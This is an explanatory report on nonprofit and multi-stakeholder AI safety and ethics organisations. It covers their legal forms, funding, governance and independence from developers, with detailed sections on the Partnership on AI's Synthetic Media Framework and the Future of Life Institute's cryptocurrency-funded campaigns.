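# Nonprofit and multi-stakeholder organisations in AI safety and ethics: roles, funding and independence from industry

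## What these organisations are and how they began

Nonprofit organisations do much of the studying, testing and criticising of artificial intelligence (AI) from outside the companies that build it. Some are research institutes with a handful of staff, some run public campaigns, and some are associations set up by the companies. Legislators and journalists often turn to them for views independent of firms with products to sell. How independent their views are depends on who pays them, who sits on their boards and what they need from developers (the companies that build the most capable models, such as Anthropic, Google, Meta, OpenAI and SpaceX's xAI).

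### Legal forms

A nonprofit is an organisation that may not distribute profit to owners. It can still run a surplus, pay its director well and hold shares in a company. In the United States, where most of the best-known AI groups are legally based, the IRS, the federal tax agency, distinguishes "nonprofit" from "tax-exempt". An organisation becomes a nonprofit by incorporating as one under state law, and it gets tax exemption from the federal government. Chung (2025), in *Tax-Exempt Organizations Under Internal Revenue Code Section 501(c)*, a guide for the US Congress, counts about thirty types of exempt organisation. Three of them matter here, and their names come from the tax code.

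A 501(c)(3) is a charity with a scientific, educational, religious or similar purpose. Donors can deduct their gifts from taxable income. In return, the charity may not take part in any campaign for or against a candidate, and lobbying may not be a "substantial part" of its activities. Most charities remain under this vague standard, which the IRS applies case by case, though many could choose a numerical test instead. This test lets a charity spend 20% of its first $500,000 of annual expenditure on lobbying, 15% of the second $500,000, 10% of the third and 5% of the rest, up to $1 million a year. A charity that spends $5 million a year may therefore spend $400,000 of it on lobbying, and one that spends $17 million reaches the ceiling. Lobbying here means trying to influence legislation. It generally excludes nonpartisan research and talking to a government agency about something other than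 a bill, so an institute can do a good deal of policy work that doesn't count towards its limit. Charities that draw on only a few donors usually count as private foundations and face tighter rules, including a 20% tax on any lobbying expenditure.

A 501(c)(4), or social welfare organisation, suits a group that mainly wants to change the law. It may lobby without limit in pursuit of its purpose, and it may campaign in elections as long as this is not its primary activity. Gifts to it are generally not tax-deductible. Chung observes that a group that qualifies for both forms will generally choose based on whether it has more need of deductible gifts or political freedom.

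The 501(c)(6) form covers business leagues, chambers of commerce, boards of trade and professional football leagues. It also covers trade associations, which serve the common interests of their member companies. These organisations have the same freedom to lobby as a 501(c)(4), and could keep their exemption even if they did nothing but lobby for their members. Members can deduct their dues as a business expense, except for the part that pays for lobbying.

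None of the three legal forms reliably shows the public who the donors are. Tax-exempt organisations generally file a yearly Form 990, a public tax return that lists their income, spending, pay and board members. An attached schedule covers large contributors, usually those who gave at least $5,000. Charities must name these contributors to the IRS, but the agency removes the names from the public copy unless the charity is a private foundation. Since 2020, advocacy groups and trade associations have not had to name donors to the IRS; they report the amounts and keep the names in their own records. An outsider who wants to know whether an AI developer's money reaches a group usually has to rely on what the group or the donor chooses to publish.

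### Four kinds of work

AI nonprofits do four main kinds of work, and many of them do more than one.

Some of these organisations research AI systems or their effects. The AI Now Institute, which began at New York University in 2017, studies the social consequences of AI and the power of the companies that sell it.

Advocacy organisations try to change what governments, companies or the public do. The Pro-Human AI Coalition, an alliance of more than 50 organisations, coordinates policy work at state, federal and international level and develops campaign messages.

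An evaluator tests a developer's models or examines its safety practices from outside. SecureBio, a biosecurity nonprofit, built the Virology Capabilities Test, a set of 322 questions with micrographs and photographs, to measure how well a model can help someone troubleshoot laboratory work on viruses. The Frontier Model Forum, the developers' own trade association, presents the test as the work of a grantee in its *Annual Report FY 2024-2025* (2025). METR, another nonprofit, measures how well AI agents carry out long tasks without human help. Such outside checks seem to be rare in the research literature. In *Epistemic Norms for AI Safety and Alignment Research*, Navaie (2026) looked at ten papers on alignment, the problem of keeping an AI system's aims compatible with human values. None cited an independent replication, an outside audit or an external attempt to break its central claim.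 With only ten papers, all coded by one person, the true share could be as high as about 28%.

The Partnership on AI sets good practice by writing down how developers ought to behave, without the force of law. It is a multi-stakeholder organisation, meaning that companies, civil society groups and academics are all members and have some say in its governance. Belfield (2020), in *Activism by the AI Community*, put its membership at more than 90 companies and nonprofits.

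Governance and money divide the field along different lines from these roles:

| Type | Example | Who governs | Who pays | What it produces |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shared-membership body | Partnership on AI | A board with company and non-company members | Companies and foundations | Guidance on good practice |
| Endowed campaigner | Future of Life Institute | Its own board | Mostly one very large past gift | Campaigns, open letters, grants |
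| Evaluator | METR | Its own board | Donors; developers supply access to models | Tests of models, reviews of safety practices |
| Critical research institute | AI Now; the Distributed AI Research Institute (DAIR) | Its own leadership | Mostly foundations | Research and criticism of industry |
| Trade association | Frontier Model Forum | Representatives of the member companies | Member fees | Technical reports, information-sharing among members |

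### A nonprofit that developers run, and one that runs a developer

Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI set up the Frontier Model Forum in 2023, and Amazon and Meta joined later. It is a 501(c)(6) organisation. Member firms fund it through fees, according to the Frontier Model Forum's *Our mission*, and an operating board of member representatives oversees its executive director. The annual report lists six board members, one from each company. Most have policy jobs, including Anthropic's head of global affairs and OpenAI's head of national security policy. A civil society group could not join, because members must show that they can develop or deploy frontier models (roughly, the most capable general-purpose ones) at scale.

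The Frontier Model Forum is small, with revenue of $2 million in its 2024 financial year and $3 million in 2025. In March 2025 its members signed an agreement to share information about vulnerabilities, threats and dangerous capabilities in their models. Other organisations would find this hard to arrange, because companies are unlikely to give such information to a critic. The Forum says that it does not lobby, although its legal form would allow it to. It also publishes technical reports on managing severe risks. One of them covers third-party assessments, so the companies being assessed help to describe what a good assessment is. In December 2026 the Forum had a framework on jailbreaks, which are ways round a model's safeguards, open for public comment, and it was to review the comments in consultation with its members.

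The Forum also awards grants through the $12 million AI Safety Fund. Its four founding companies and several philanthropic donors supported the fund, whose grantees have included SecureBio. The Meridian Institute, an outside body, ran the fund at first. When Meridian announced in June 2025 that it was closing, the Forum took over, and that November it awarded more than $5.2 million to 11 recipients for work that included evaluating AI agents. A trade association of developers therefore picks some of the people who design tests for developers' models. This does not necessarily distort any grant, but the fund no longer has an outside manager.

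At OpenAI, by contrast, a nonprofit controls a company. OpenAI began in 2015 as a nonprofit and added a for-profit subsidiary in 2019. According to OpenAI's *Our structure*, since a restructuring in October 2025 the nonprofit has been the OpenAI Foundation and the business has been OpenAI Group, a public benefit corporation, which must advance a stated mission as well as make money. The Foundation held 26% of the shares after the restructuring, slightly less than Microsoft, but its control comes from its sole power to appoint the company's directors and replace them at any time. A special class of share would preserve this power even if the Foundation sold its whole stake (Bracy, 2026, *We got California to intervene about OpenAI's corporate switch from nonprofit status*).

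A charity formally governs one of the largest developers, but the two boards have largely the same members. Under the 2025 plan, seven of the Foundation's eight directors, including chief executive Sam Altman, also sat on the company's board. The eighth, Zico Kolter, chairs the safety committee and was to attend company board meetings without a vote. OpenAI said a second director would move to the same position within a year.

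The two are also tied financially. Slashdot's *OpenAI's Nonprofit Becomes Largest US Charity, With $167 Billion* (2026), which quotes The New York Times, reports that the Foundation began 2025 with about $14 million on hand and ended it with a stake worth about $167 billion. It gave about $41 million in grants that year. The Chronicle of Philanthropy's *Why the $130 Billion OpenAI Foundation Has Other Nonprofits on Edge* reports that OpenAI's chair, Bret Taylor, sees the link as a strength because the nonprofit has more to give away if the company does well. The link also means that the body responsible for overseeing the company's safety practices grows richer as the company's shares rise.

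### From the first institutes to 2026

The oldest AI safety groups predate the industry they are concerned with. Eliezer Yudkowsky and others founded the Singularity Institute for Artificial Intelligence, now the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, in 2000, and the philosopher Nick Bostrom founded the Future of Humanity Institute at Oxford in 2005. Both studied the dangers of machines more capable than people when few computer scientists thought the question worth studying. The Future of Life Institute followed in 2014. A conference in Puerto Rico in January 2015 brought the subject into mainstream AI research, and the open letter that came out of it gathered more than 8,000 signatures, according to Belfield.

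Several more organisations started over the next three years. OpenAI began in December 2015, and the Center for Human-Compatible AI, a university research group, in August 2016. Amazon, Facebook, DeepMind, IBM and Microsoft founded the Partnership on AI that September. Two of those companies' best-known critics started soon after. The Algorithmic Justice League, which campaigns against bias in AI systems, dates from November 2016, and AI Now from a year later.

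Evaluators came later, when models had become capable enough that outsiders wanted to test them for dangerous abilities. METR began as a team at another nonprofit, the Alignment Research Center, and became a separate organisation in 2023, the same year that AI developers created the Frontier Model Forum.

Since 2025, OpenAI's restructuring has produced the largest charity in the United States, and the Pro-Human AI Coalition has brought together dozens of campaigning and research groups. OpenAI said in September 2026 that it was working with Anthropic and Google on a new standards body, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI, Anthropic and Google are working to create an AI standards body* (2026). *Google, OpenAI, Anthropic plan a Standards Authority for Frontier AI* (Stan, 2026), citing the technology news outlet The Information, reports that the companies hope to launch it by early 2027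 and model it on FINRA, the organisation through which US brokerage firms regulate themselves. They first wanted federal oversight, but a draft White House order failed to win enough support inside the administration, and the present plan has no government role. The authority would reportedly set standards for testing models before release and for certifying outside auditors. If it opens in that form, developers will help decide who qualifies as an evaluator.

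### Why "safety" and "ethics" groups had different funders

For most of this history the field had two camps. "Safety" groups worked on the risk of humans losing control of very capable AI systems, with human extinction as the worst case. "Ethics" groups worked on harms that people were already suffering, such as biased decisions and surveillance.

*Mind the Gap! Pathways Towards Unifying AI Safety and Ethics Research* (Roytburg and Miller, 2025) traces the safety camp to Bostrom and Yudkowsky and stresses the influence of effective altruism, a movement that seeks the most good per unit of money or effort. Donors who reason that way can see even a small reduction in the risk of extinction as excellent value, and they came to fund much of AI safety. The ethics camp drew on social science and law, and a series of scandals brought it attention. *The Contestation of Tech Ethics* (Green, 2021)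 lists several, including the news organisation ProPublica's 2016 finding that an algorithm used in criminal courts wrongly flagged Black defendants at twice the rate of white ones. This was a civil rights problem, and large American foundations with a record in civil rights, such as Ford and MacArthur, began to make grants on technology too.

The camps also quarrelled over resources. Ethics researchers argued that attention to speculative catastrophes took money and talent away from people whom AI was already harming. Those on the engineering side complained that calls for justice were too hard to turn into changes to a model. Roytburg and Miller measured the resulting distance in 6,442 conference papers from 2020 to 2025 and found that 83.1% of collaborations stayed within one camp. The split is less clean than that figure suggests, since 51% of the authors with two or more papers had used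 the vocabulary of both camps. The study did not examine grants, so the idea that separate funders helped to keep the camps apart is plausible but remains a guess.

### Four senses of "independent"

People who call an AI group independent may have any of four things in mind.

An organisation is financially independent if no developer, and nobody with a large stake in one, could cripple it by withholding money. An endowment, meaning invested funds large enough to pay for years of work without new donations, comes close to securing this independence. The Frontier Model Forum is not financially independent because it relies on fees from its member developers.

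Independence in governance depends on who chooses the board and who can dismiss the director. It can differ from financial independence, since a charity might elect its own board and still get most of its income from one company. The OpenAI Foundation has full legal power over a developer, but most of its directors also sit on that developer's board.

An organisation is independent in its daily work if its staff can choose their own questions, get the data and models they need, and publish without a developer's permission. Evaluators are the most exposed to pressure from developers, because even a developer that neither funds an evaluator nor sits on its board can refuse it access to the next model.

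An organisation is independent in the eyes of the public if a reasonable outsider who knew the facts would trust its judgement. An evaluator funded by a developer may fail this test even if it resists every pressure. Outsiders often cannot get the facts. A charity's public tax return can look much the same whether it has no industry donors or one very large one.

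## Shared governance: the Partnership on AI

Companies and nonprofits hold equal numbers of seats on the board of the Partnership on AI, but only the companies pay to belong. The Partnership is one of the oldest bodies in which AI developers and their critics write guidance together, and its record gives some idea of how much nonprofits gain from a formal share in governance.

### Who decides what

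Apple joined the Partnership's founding technology companies in 2017. Partnership on AI's *Transparency and Governance* describes a wider founding coalition that included civil society groups and universities, but the companies provided the multi-year grants that supported its first years. Unlike the Frontier Model Forum, the Partnership is a 501(c)(3) charity, so it cannot legally exist just to serve its members.

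The Partnership's bylaws require as many directors from nonprofits as from companies. The first board had six of each, with Google and DeepMind sharing one seat and alternating each year. A nonprofit seat doesn't guarantee independence from AI developers. ProPublica's *Partnership On Ai To Benefit People And Society*, which compiles the charity's tax returns, lists Dario Amodei as a director in 2017. At the time, he worked at OpenAI, which was still a nonprofit, and he now runs Anthropic.

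For most of the Partnership's existence, its chair has come from one of the companies that first funded it. Eric Horvitz of Microsoft was chair from 2017 to 2023, followed by Jerremy Holland of Apple. Jatin Aythora, who directs research and development at the BBC, became chair in 2026. The Partnership also announced two new vice-chairs, one from the bank Capital One and one from the AI Equity Lab.

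An organisation becomes a member, or "partner", by applying to the board for approval. Member companies make a charitable contribution each year. Nonprofits pay no dues, according to *Regulating Reality* (Leibowicz, 2025), which the Partnership's head of AI and media integrity wrote as a doctoral student at Oxford. The Partnership has more than 120 members, most of them civil society groups. The members listed in its *Annual Report 2025* include Google, Meta, OpenAI, the American Civil Liberties Union (ACLU) and AI Now, a critic of the industry. Anthropic and xAI are not listed.

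The Partnership's directors approve its overall strategy and research programme, but they may not decide the content or outcome of any project. This rule is meant to stop a founding company from blocking findings that would hurt its profits. The main company gifts are general operating support, which the Partnership may spend on anything within its mission, so a company can't use them to buy a particular report. Company directors still have a say in which topics enter the programme, and each company can decide every year whether to give again.

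The Partnership's conflict-of-interest policy, as summarised in its tax return, requires directors and senior staff to tell the board about any financial interest they have in a transaction the board is considering. This is of limited use here, because the more usual conflict at the Partnership would arise when a director's employer stands to lose from a recommendation, which involves no transaction.

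In October 2025 the Partnership added an expert council, called SAIGE, to support the independence and rigour of its work. Seven of the 13 first members work at universities, and the others include people from OpenAI, Microsoft and the AI company Hugging Face. The OpenAI member, Joaquin Quiñonero Candela, was a director of the Partnership from 2017 to 2021. Rebecca Finlay, the Partnership's chief executive, chairs the council, which acts as an internal adviser. The council may well improve the research, but it looks like a weak safeguard for independence, because Finlay both answers for the work and runs the meetings, and the announcement mentions no power to publish a disagreement.

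### Money and reserves

The Partnership on AI reports that its 2025 revenue was 53% corporate and 47% philanthropic. Its latest detailed accounts, in its 2024 Form 990 (*Return of Organization Exempt From Income Tax*), show revenue of $9,023,889, spending of $8,372,133 and net assets of $7,244,963. If the Partnership could spend all of its net assets, they would cover a little over ten months of spending at the 2024 rate.

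Tax returns compiled by ProPublica show that the Partnership used to have much larger reserves relative to its spending. The last column divides each year's closing net assets by that year's spending.

| Year | Revenue ($m) | Spending ($m) | Net assets ($m) | Months of spending in reserve |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2018 | 10.2 | 3.0 | 13.9 | 56 |
| 2019 | 6.1 | 7.2 | 12.8 | 21 |
| 2020 | 7.7 | 8.5 | 12.0 | 17 |
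| 2021 | 6.0 | 8.5 | 9.6 | 14 |
| 2022 | 6.6 | 8.0 | 8.1 | 12 |
| 2023 | 6.5 | 8.0 | 6.6 | 10 |
| 2024 | 9.0 | 8.4 | 7.2 | 10 |

The Partnership took in $17.7 million in 2017 and 2018 and spent $3.8 million. It then ran a deficit for five consecutive years. Leibowicz reports that philanthropy supplies a growing share of its income, which should make it less dependent on companies. But in 2018 its reserves could have sustained it for years without any donors, and as they shrink it becomes more dependent on the donors it has.

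If all the companies had stopped giving in 2024, the Partnership would have had about $4.2 million of income against $8.4 million of spending, assuming the 2025 split between corporate and other funding also applied that year. Its reserves would have covered the gap for about 21 months, long enough to find other funders or shrink in an orderly way. Losing every company is unlikely, however. Losing one or two large donors is a more realistic worry, and the tax return suggests that the Partnership depends heavily on a small number of donors.

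To show that it isn't a private foundation, the Partnership reports on the form how much of its funding came from large donors' gifts above a threshold of 2% of total support per donor, or about $700,000 each for 2020 to 2024. The amounts above the threshold totalled $15.0 million, or 45% of all contributions. The large donors' full share must be higher, because this total excludes the first $700,000 from each of them. The public form doesn't name these donors, so it doesn't show how many are companies.

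The share of funding that traces back to companies may be higher than 53%, because the annual report doesn't explain whether money from a company's foundation counts as corporate or philanthropic. The partner list includes the MetLife Foundation and Google.org, Google's charitable arm, which is listed separately from Google. Any company foundation money counted in the philanthropic 47% would raise the share, but the published figures don't show by how much. In May 2026, Partnership on AI also announced a $500,000 grant from a "collaborative philanthropic initiative", equal to about 6% of a year's spending.

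### One piece of guidance, from draft to use

The best-documented product of this arrangement is *PAI's Responsible Practices for Synthetic Media*, usually called the Synthetic Media Framework. Synthetic media are images, video and audio that AI has generated or altered. Drafting ran from January 2022 to January 2023. A steering committee and a working group each met every two weeks, and staff held one-to-one meetings and took public comments. More than 50 organisations took part, including start-ups, social media platforms, newsrooms and human rights groups. The Partnership deliberately limited the role of policymakers. Companies could argue over the text, but the Partnership's own staff were the "primary arbiter" of its wording.

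The Framework has recommendations for three groups. Those who build the tools should make it possible to disclose synthetic content, either directly with a visible label or indirectly with a watermark or embedded data. Creators should be open about how they got consent from the people they depict. Distributors, such as social media platforms, should disclose synthetic content when they detect it with confidence, and should publish a policy they intend to enforce. Much of the language is soft. Builders, for instance, should make "best efforts" to embed signals and should keep their output detectable "without stifling innovation in photorealism". The Partnership likens the document to a constitution rather than a set of laws, and does not audit or certify anyone.

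Ten organisations backed the Framework at its launch in February 2023. Meedan, a nonprofit that makes software for fact-checkers, lists them as Adobe, the BBC, the Canadian broadcaster CBC/Radio-Canada, the dating app Bumble, OpenAI, TikTok, the human rights group WITNESS and the start-ups Synthesia, D-ID and Respeecher. Google, Meta and Microsoft were among those that joined later, and the total reached 18. Each supporter promised an annual case study on how the Framework applied to its own work. Leibowicz and Cardona conceded in *From Principles to Practices* (2024) that the Partnership couldn't make anyone follow the guidelines, but could insist on the reporting.

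Even the reporting seems to have stopped after one case study per supporter. Ten supporters delivered case studies in March 2024, five more followed that November, and the annual report calls the three from 2025 the "final round". The published collection holds 18 case studies from 18 supporters, although the first ten had agreed in early 2023 to report every year.

In the case studies, CBC News and the BBC reached opposite decisions about using AI to conceal people's identities. The CBC decided against doing so for a source, partly because its audience didn't yet know enough about synthetic media. The BBC swapped the faces of people in a documentary about Alcoholics Anonymous and told viewers so in the narration and captions. Bumble and TikTok said they could detect synthetic content more easily if AI toolmakers embedded signals in it, so a platform's ability to follow the Framework depends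 partly on other companies. OpenAI described how it had changed course on detecting AI-written text, an account that Leibowicz and Cardona singled out for its frankness.

Some contributors used the exercise to question labels, the Framework's main remedy. In Partnership on AI's *How Google’s research informed its approach to direct disclosure*, Google argues that a simple "AI or not" label can make it harder for people to judge what to trust. That argument suits Google, which would have to apply the labels, but several of the people Leibowicz interviewed from outside industry made it too. Stanford researchers wrote that visible labels do little about AI-generated images of child sexual abuse. Their case was among the five that Partnership on AI (2024) released that November, so the Partnership was willing to publish criticism of its own approach.

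The case studies can't show whether companies generally follow the guidance. Every company reported on itself, and no outsider checked the reports against company records. The template was open-ended, so each company could choose its topic and how much to reveal, although the Partnership's staff pressed for more detail. Companies have little reason to volunteer examples of breaking the recommendations. The supporters had also chosen to take part, so their reports are weak evidence of what other companies do.

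It is just as hard to tell whether the Framework caused any of the good practice in the reports. In its summary of Adobe's case study, Partnership on AI credits the Framework with guiding the disclosures built into Firefly, Adobe's image generator. But according to Leibowicz, Adobe had been working with Microsoft, Twitter and The New York Times since 2020 on a way to attach a signed record of origin to images. Firefly uses the standard that grew out of this work, so Adobe might well have built the same disclosures without the Framework.

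The Partnership's staff don't claim much more than this. In their final recommendations, *Safeguarding Trust and Dignity in the Age of AI-Generated Media*, Leibowicz and Cardona (2025) describe the 18 cases as a "limited sample". They also suggest that organisations consider third-party verification where the stakes are high, which the Framework itself doesn't have.

The guidance on foundation models, the large general-purpose models behind products such as chatbots, has concentrated on documentation. One 2025 report examined how companies record the effects of their models after release, and NIST, the US standards agency, cited it in a report. Partnership on AI's *Policy Alignment on AI Transparency* compared the documentation expected of developers under eight policy frameworks to see whether a company could satisfy them all. This work is probably most useful to regulators, who don't have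 to wait for companies to provide documentation voluntarily.

### Why Access Now left

Access Now, an international digital rights organisation, joined the Partnership in 2019, describing ethical principles as only a first step and hoping to help create and enforce ways of holding companies to account. It resigned on 13 October 2020, about a year later.

Access Now gave three main reasons in its resignation letter. It found that civil society had an "increasingly smaller role" in the Partnership. It had seen no sign that membership changed companies' attitudes or led them to consult civil society systematically. It also said the members disagreed so deeply that their joint work was of little use to an organisation with firm positions. Access Now wanted red lines and human rights impact assessments, while others preferred an approach based on ethics or risk management. In particular, it wanted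 a ban on facial recognition and other biometric technology that enables mass surveillance, and it had concluded that the Partnership would never support one.

In reply, Terah Lyons, then the Partnership's executive director, told VentureBeat (2020) that changing industry practice takes a long time and that the organisation had been running programmes for only two years. Lyons pointed to incremental changes, such as Facebook and Microsoft taking part in a contest the Partnership oversaw to build software that detects deepfakes. Lyons also said that work on fairness and transparency had influenced companies, but declined to name the participants. On facial recognition, the Partnership chose case by case where it could have the most effect, and it had produced an educational resource without taking a side.

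The reply about time was reasonable in 2020, when the Partnership was four years old. It was also impossible to check, since Lyons's best examples were either anonymous or cases of companies taking part in something, such as a contest, which isn't evidence that a company has changed how it runs its products. Access Now had observed the Partnership for only a year, and it asked for something that a consensus-based body could hardly deliver while two board members, Amazon and Microsoft, were well-known sellers of facial recognition. Both companies suspended sales of the technology to US police in June 2020, during the largest protests in the country's history, but VentureBeat doesn't credit the Partnership with any part in the suspensions.

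### The case for staying

Other rights groups had the same objection to facial recognition but didn't resign over it. The ACLU, Amnesty International and the Electronic Frontier Foundation were all members at the time of the resignation, and all three had led or supported campaigns for bans. Membership evidently didn't require them to give up or keep quiet about their positions. Such a group could push for a ban in public and still use the Partnership to learn what companies were planning.

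Nonprofits that work on narrower problems have given more practical reasons for taking part. Thorn, which works to protect children from sexual abuse, contributed a case study on preventing the misuse of AI models and argued that no organisation could solve the problem alone. Meedan valued clear guidance on disclosure because people constantly ask fact-checkers whether an image is real. Both organisations need engineers to build something differently, and direct contact with them helps, but neither needs the companies to give up a line of business.

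Leibowicz's study has the most direct evidence on what participants think. It draws on 23 interviews, 13 with people whose organisations had taken part in the Framework or the deepfake contest and ten with policymakers who had not. A civil society participant said that the Partnership "is ultimately financially interested in Facebook being happy", but thought there was "just enough distance" because the Partnership would lose its reason to exist if it did too much for industry. Others valued it for moving faster than legislators and showing them what might work. But an industry participant who had worked on voluntary commitments said that they don't motivate action, and that without "any teeth, it's very difficult".

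Leibowicz declares an obvious conflict of interest, as an employee of the Partnership who led both projects the study examines and knew many of the interviewees. Only three interviewees came from civil society, and their organisations had all chosen to take part, so the study doesn't capture the views of groups that left. The study still deserves attention, because a promotional exercise would not include remarks as unflattering as the one about Facebook.

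The best argument for a nonprofit to stay in the Partnership may be that voluntary guidance can later become compulsory. In 2026 the Partnership published a report on applying the EU's code of practice for AI-generated media. Its new European committee used the report in a discussion, according to the American University of Paris' *Partnership on AI European Steering Committee*. If regulators adopt ideas from such work, a nonprofit that helped to shape them will have influenced companies that would otherwise have ignored it. So far this shows that the Partnership takes part in discussions in Europe, but not yet that it has changed a rule.

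### Whether equal seats give equal power

Because nonprofits hold as many board seats as companies, company directors alone can't outvote them on strategy or on who may join. No director, whether from a company or a nonprofit, is supposed to interfere with a project's findings. Civil society groups have nothing comparable at the Frontier Model Forum.

The balance is different outside the boardroom, where a company that dislikes a recommendation can ignore it and carry on as before, and risks only some embarrassment. A nonprofit has no equivalent option. It joined to change what companies do, so it has failed if nobody follows the advice. The company can still point to its membership alongside the ACLU, whether or not it has changed anything.

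An evenly divided board and a drafting process that seeks agreement also make it easier to block a proposal than to pass one, which favours whichever side prefers no position. The topics that VentureBeat reported on in 2020 fit this pattern. The Partnership opposed the use of algorithms to assess defendants before trial, a business its founders were not known for. It took no position on facial recognition, which two of them sold. It had done no research on how AI concentrates power in large technology companies, although a congressional inquiry had just accused four of its corporate members of monopoly. Three topics are too few to prove anything, and Lyons's explanation, that the Partnership picked the subjects where it could help most, would also account for them. The pattern could also arise without any pressure from company directors, because staff who know that members will never agree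 on a subject have good reason to spend their time on another.

Participation also takes staff time, which is harder for small organisations to spare. Nonprofits join for free, but the Framework took a year of fortnightly meetings. A large company can send someone from its policy team, while a small charity may have to take its only technology specialist off other work. *Aiming for AI Interoperability* (2026) argues that civil society needs sustained, independent funding for this kind of work, as well as a voice in setting a body's scope and priorities. The Partnership's board gives nonprofits some of that voice, but a board seat doesn't come with funding for the staff needed to make use of it.

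VentureBeat found that the Partnership rarely disclosed which members had contributed to a policy paper. Without access to the drafts or a record of who objected to what, outsiders cannot tell whether a softly worded recommendation reflects a company's pressure or honest doubt about the technology.

The nonprofits can still threaten to leave, and this is their main source of power if the interviewee who spoke of "just enough distance" was right. VentureBeat named four rights groups as members in 2020: the ACLU, Amnesty International, the Electronic Frontier Foundation and Human Rights Watch. Only the ACLU is on the 2025 list. The list gives no reasons for the other three's absence, which may be due to something as ordinary as a shortage of staff. The Partnership's membership grew over the same period, with 13 partners joining in 2025 alone. It can evidently continue without several of its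 best-known critics, which weakens the threat unless many nonprofits leave together.

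## Living on an endowment: the Future of Life Institute

The Future of Life Institute is a US charity that makes grants and campaigns against large-scale risks from technology, mainly the risk of people losing control of very capable AI. It has no member companies. Nearly all of its money comes from a single gift of cryptocurrency, so it has had little need to raise funds since 2021. The donor now objects to the institute's political campaigning but has little power to stop it.

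### From research grants to campaigns

Five people founded the institute in 2014: the physicists Max Tegmark and Anthony Aguirre, the researchers Meia Chita-Tegmark and Viktoriya Krakovna, and Jaan Tallinn, who had made a fortune from Skype. Its first large project was a grant programme for academic research on AI safety, the first in the world according to the institute's *Finances*. Elon Musk gave $10 million for it, and about $7 million went to 37 projects in the first round. The grants gave university researchers a reason to take up a subject that had mostly been studied at a few small institutes, though some might have taken it up without the money.

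The institute was small at that stage. Tax returns in ProPublica's *Future Of Life Institute* show donations of $13.5 million over its first seven years and no spending on salaries. If all of Musk's $10 million passed through the accounts, it made up about three-quarters of the total. The EA Forum, a discussion site for effective altruists, also lists grants of $1.9 million from Open Philanthropy and $500,000 from the Survival and Flourishing Fund. In 2020 the institute raised only $482,000.

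The institute had already started campaigning before the 2021 gift. In 2017 it released *Slaughterbots*, a short film about autonomous weapons, and in 2018 it drafted a letter calling for laws against them, which Musk and Demis Hassabis of DeepMind signed. The gift let it campaign much more and hire staff for it. By 2024 its six best-paid staff included directors of policy, US policy and communications.

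### Letters, laws and grades

In its best-known letter, published in March 2023, the institute asked developers to stop training systems more powerful than GPT-4, then OpenAI's best model, for at least six months. It asked governments to impose a moratorium if the companies refused. Musk signed the letter, as did Apple's co-founder Steve Wozniak and the deep-learning pioneer Yoshua Bengio. As Musk had predicted, no leading developer paused, but the letter raised the institute's political standing. That October, Chuck Schumer, then the US Senate majority leader, invited it to give selected senators its views on regulation.

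The letter also drew criticism from the ethics camp, including Emily Bender, Timnit Gebru and Margaret Mitchell, who had co-written a paper it cited. Mitchell objected that the letter took questionable ideas for granted, ignored harm that AI was already doing and promoted a view of AI that benefited the institute's supporters.

The EU's AI Act is the institute's best claim to have changed a law. The institute pressed legislators to cover general-purpose systems such as GPT-4, and the Act, which came into force in August 2024, does cover them. Tegmark and Aguirre write in the Future of Life Institute's *2024 Annual Report* (2026) that they "helped shape" the law. A specific demand that appears in the final text is better evidence of influence than most campaigners can offer, but it doesn't prove that the institute made the difference. ChatGPT was released during the negotiations and gave legislators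 another reason to think about general-purpose models.

Its other efforts in 2024 achieved less. The institute had centred its American work on SB 1047, a California bill on the safety of the most capable models, but the governor vetoed it. Its staff also attended conferences on autonomous weapons in Freetown and in Vienna, where 144 states were represented. The meetings added to the support for a treaty but did not produce one.

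That year the institute also released its first AI Safety Index, for which a panel of outside experts graded the safety practices of OpenAI, Anthropic, Meta, Google DeepMind, xAI and the Chinese company Zhipu AI. Some companies had written safety frameworks and assessed risks, while others lacked the most basic safeguards. The panel concluded that the companies openly trying to build artificial general intelligence (AGI), roughly AI that can do most things people can, had no adequate strategy for keeping it under human control. One panellist, the computer scientist Stuart Russell, said that nothing the companies were doing provided "any kind of quantitative guarantee of safety". A group that depended on donations from any of the six would have found it hard to publish these findings and harder to convince readers of them. In its annual report, the institute noted the wide attention the Index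 received but mentioned no company that had changed its practices because of it.

In October 2025 the institute went much further than a six-month pause. Its Statement on Superintelligence called for a ban on developing AI that far exceeds human abilities, to last until scientists broadly agree that it can be done safely and the public strongly supports it. The signatories included Bengio, the Nobel laureate Geoffrey Hinton, Prince Harry and Steve Bannon, once Donald Trump's chief strategist. In a poll released with the statement, 64% of Americans agreed that superintelligence should not be developed until it is provably safe and controllable, but no ban has followed.

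The mixture of left and right was deliberate. According to *Strange Bedfellows* (2026), the institute brought about 90 leaders to a secret meeting in New Orleans without telling them beforehand who else was coming. (The article dates the meeting to January 2025, apparently a mistake for 2026.) The meeting led to a campaign called Protect What's Human, with $8 million of advertising, and to the Pro-Human AI Declaration of March 2026, which more than 700 public figures signed. The signatories demand a ban on superintelligence until developers can prove it safe, compulsory testing of consumer products before release, and criminal liability for executives in the worst cases. By September more than a million people had signed.

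The institute shares the steering committee of a wider alliance, the Pro-Human AI Coalition, with Project Liberty, the Omidyar Network, Ergo Impact and Mila, an AI research institute in Quebec. The coalition lists Aguirre as one of its five co-founders, along with Frank McCourt, the founder of Project Liberty. It is too new to have measurable results, but it plans to design its own AI systems and to work with countries other than the United States and China.

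In March 2026 Florida's governor, Ron DeSantis, directed state agencies to work with the institute on training for crisis counsellors and on a form for reporting harm from AI companions. This is a smaller result, but it is easier to trace than the effect of a million signatures because it links the institute by name to a government action.

### How a joke currency became several hundred million dollars

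Vitalik Buterin is a co-founder of Ethereum, the network behind one of the largest cryptocurrencies. In 2021 the creators of Shiba Inu, a joke cryptocurrency, sent him half of its supply as a publicity stunt. CryptoPotato's *Vitalik Buterin Distances Himself From FLI’s Push on AI Safety* reports that the coins' value on paper quickly rose past $1 billion, and that Buterin, who expected the bubble to burst, hurried to get rid of them. He exchanged some for Ethereum's own currency and gave the proceeds to various causes, then gave half of the remaining coins to CryptoRelief, a medical relief effort in India, and the other half to the institute.

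So few people were trading the coins that a large sale was likely to push the price down. Buterin therefore expected the institute to raise much less than it did. By his account, it raised about $500 million.

Other sources give larger sums, mostly because they measure the gift at a different moment. The institute's 2021 tax return shows contributions of $670.5 million, nearly all of them from Buterin, valued when they arrived. The institute then lost $123.6 million selling assets, which left about $547 million, and it ended the year with net assets of $537.1 million. Buterin's round figure is close to what the institute could spend. The Future of Life Institute's *Statements of Financial Position* record a further loss of $150.8 million on investments in 2022, bringing losses over the two years to about 40% of the gift's original value.

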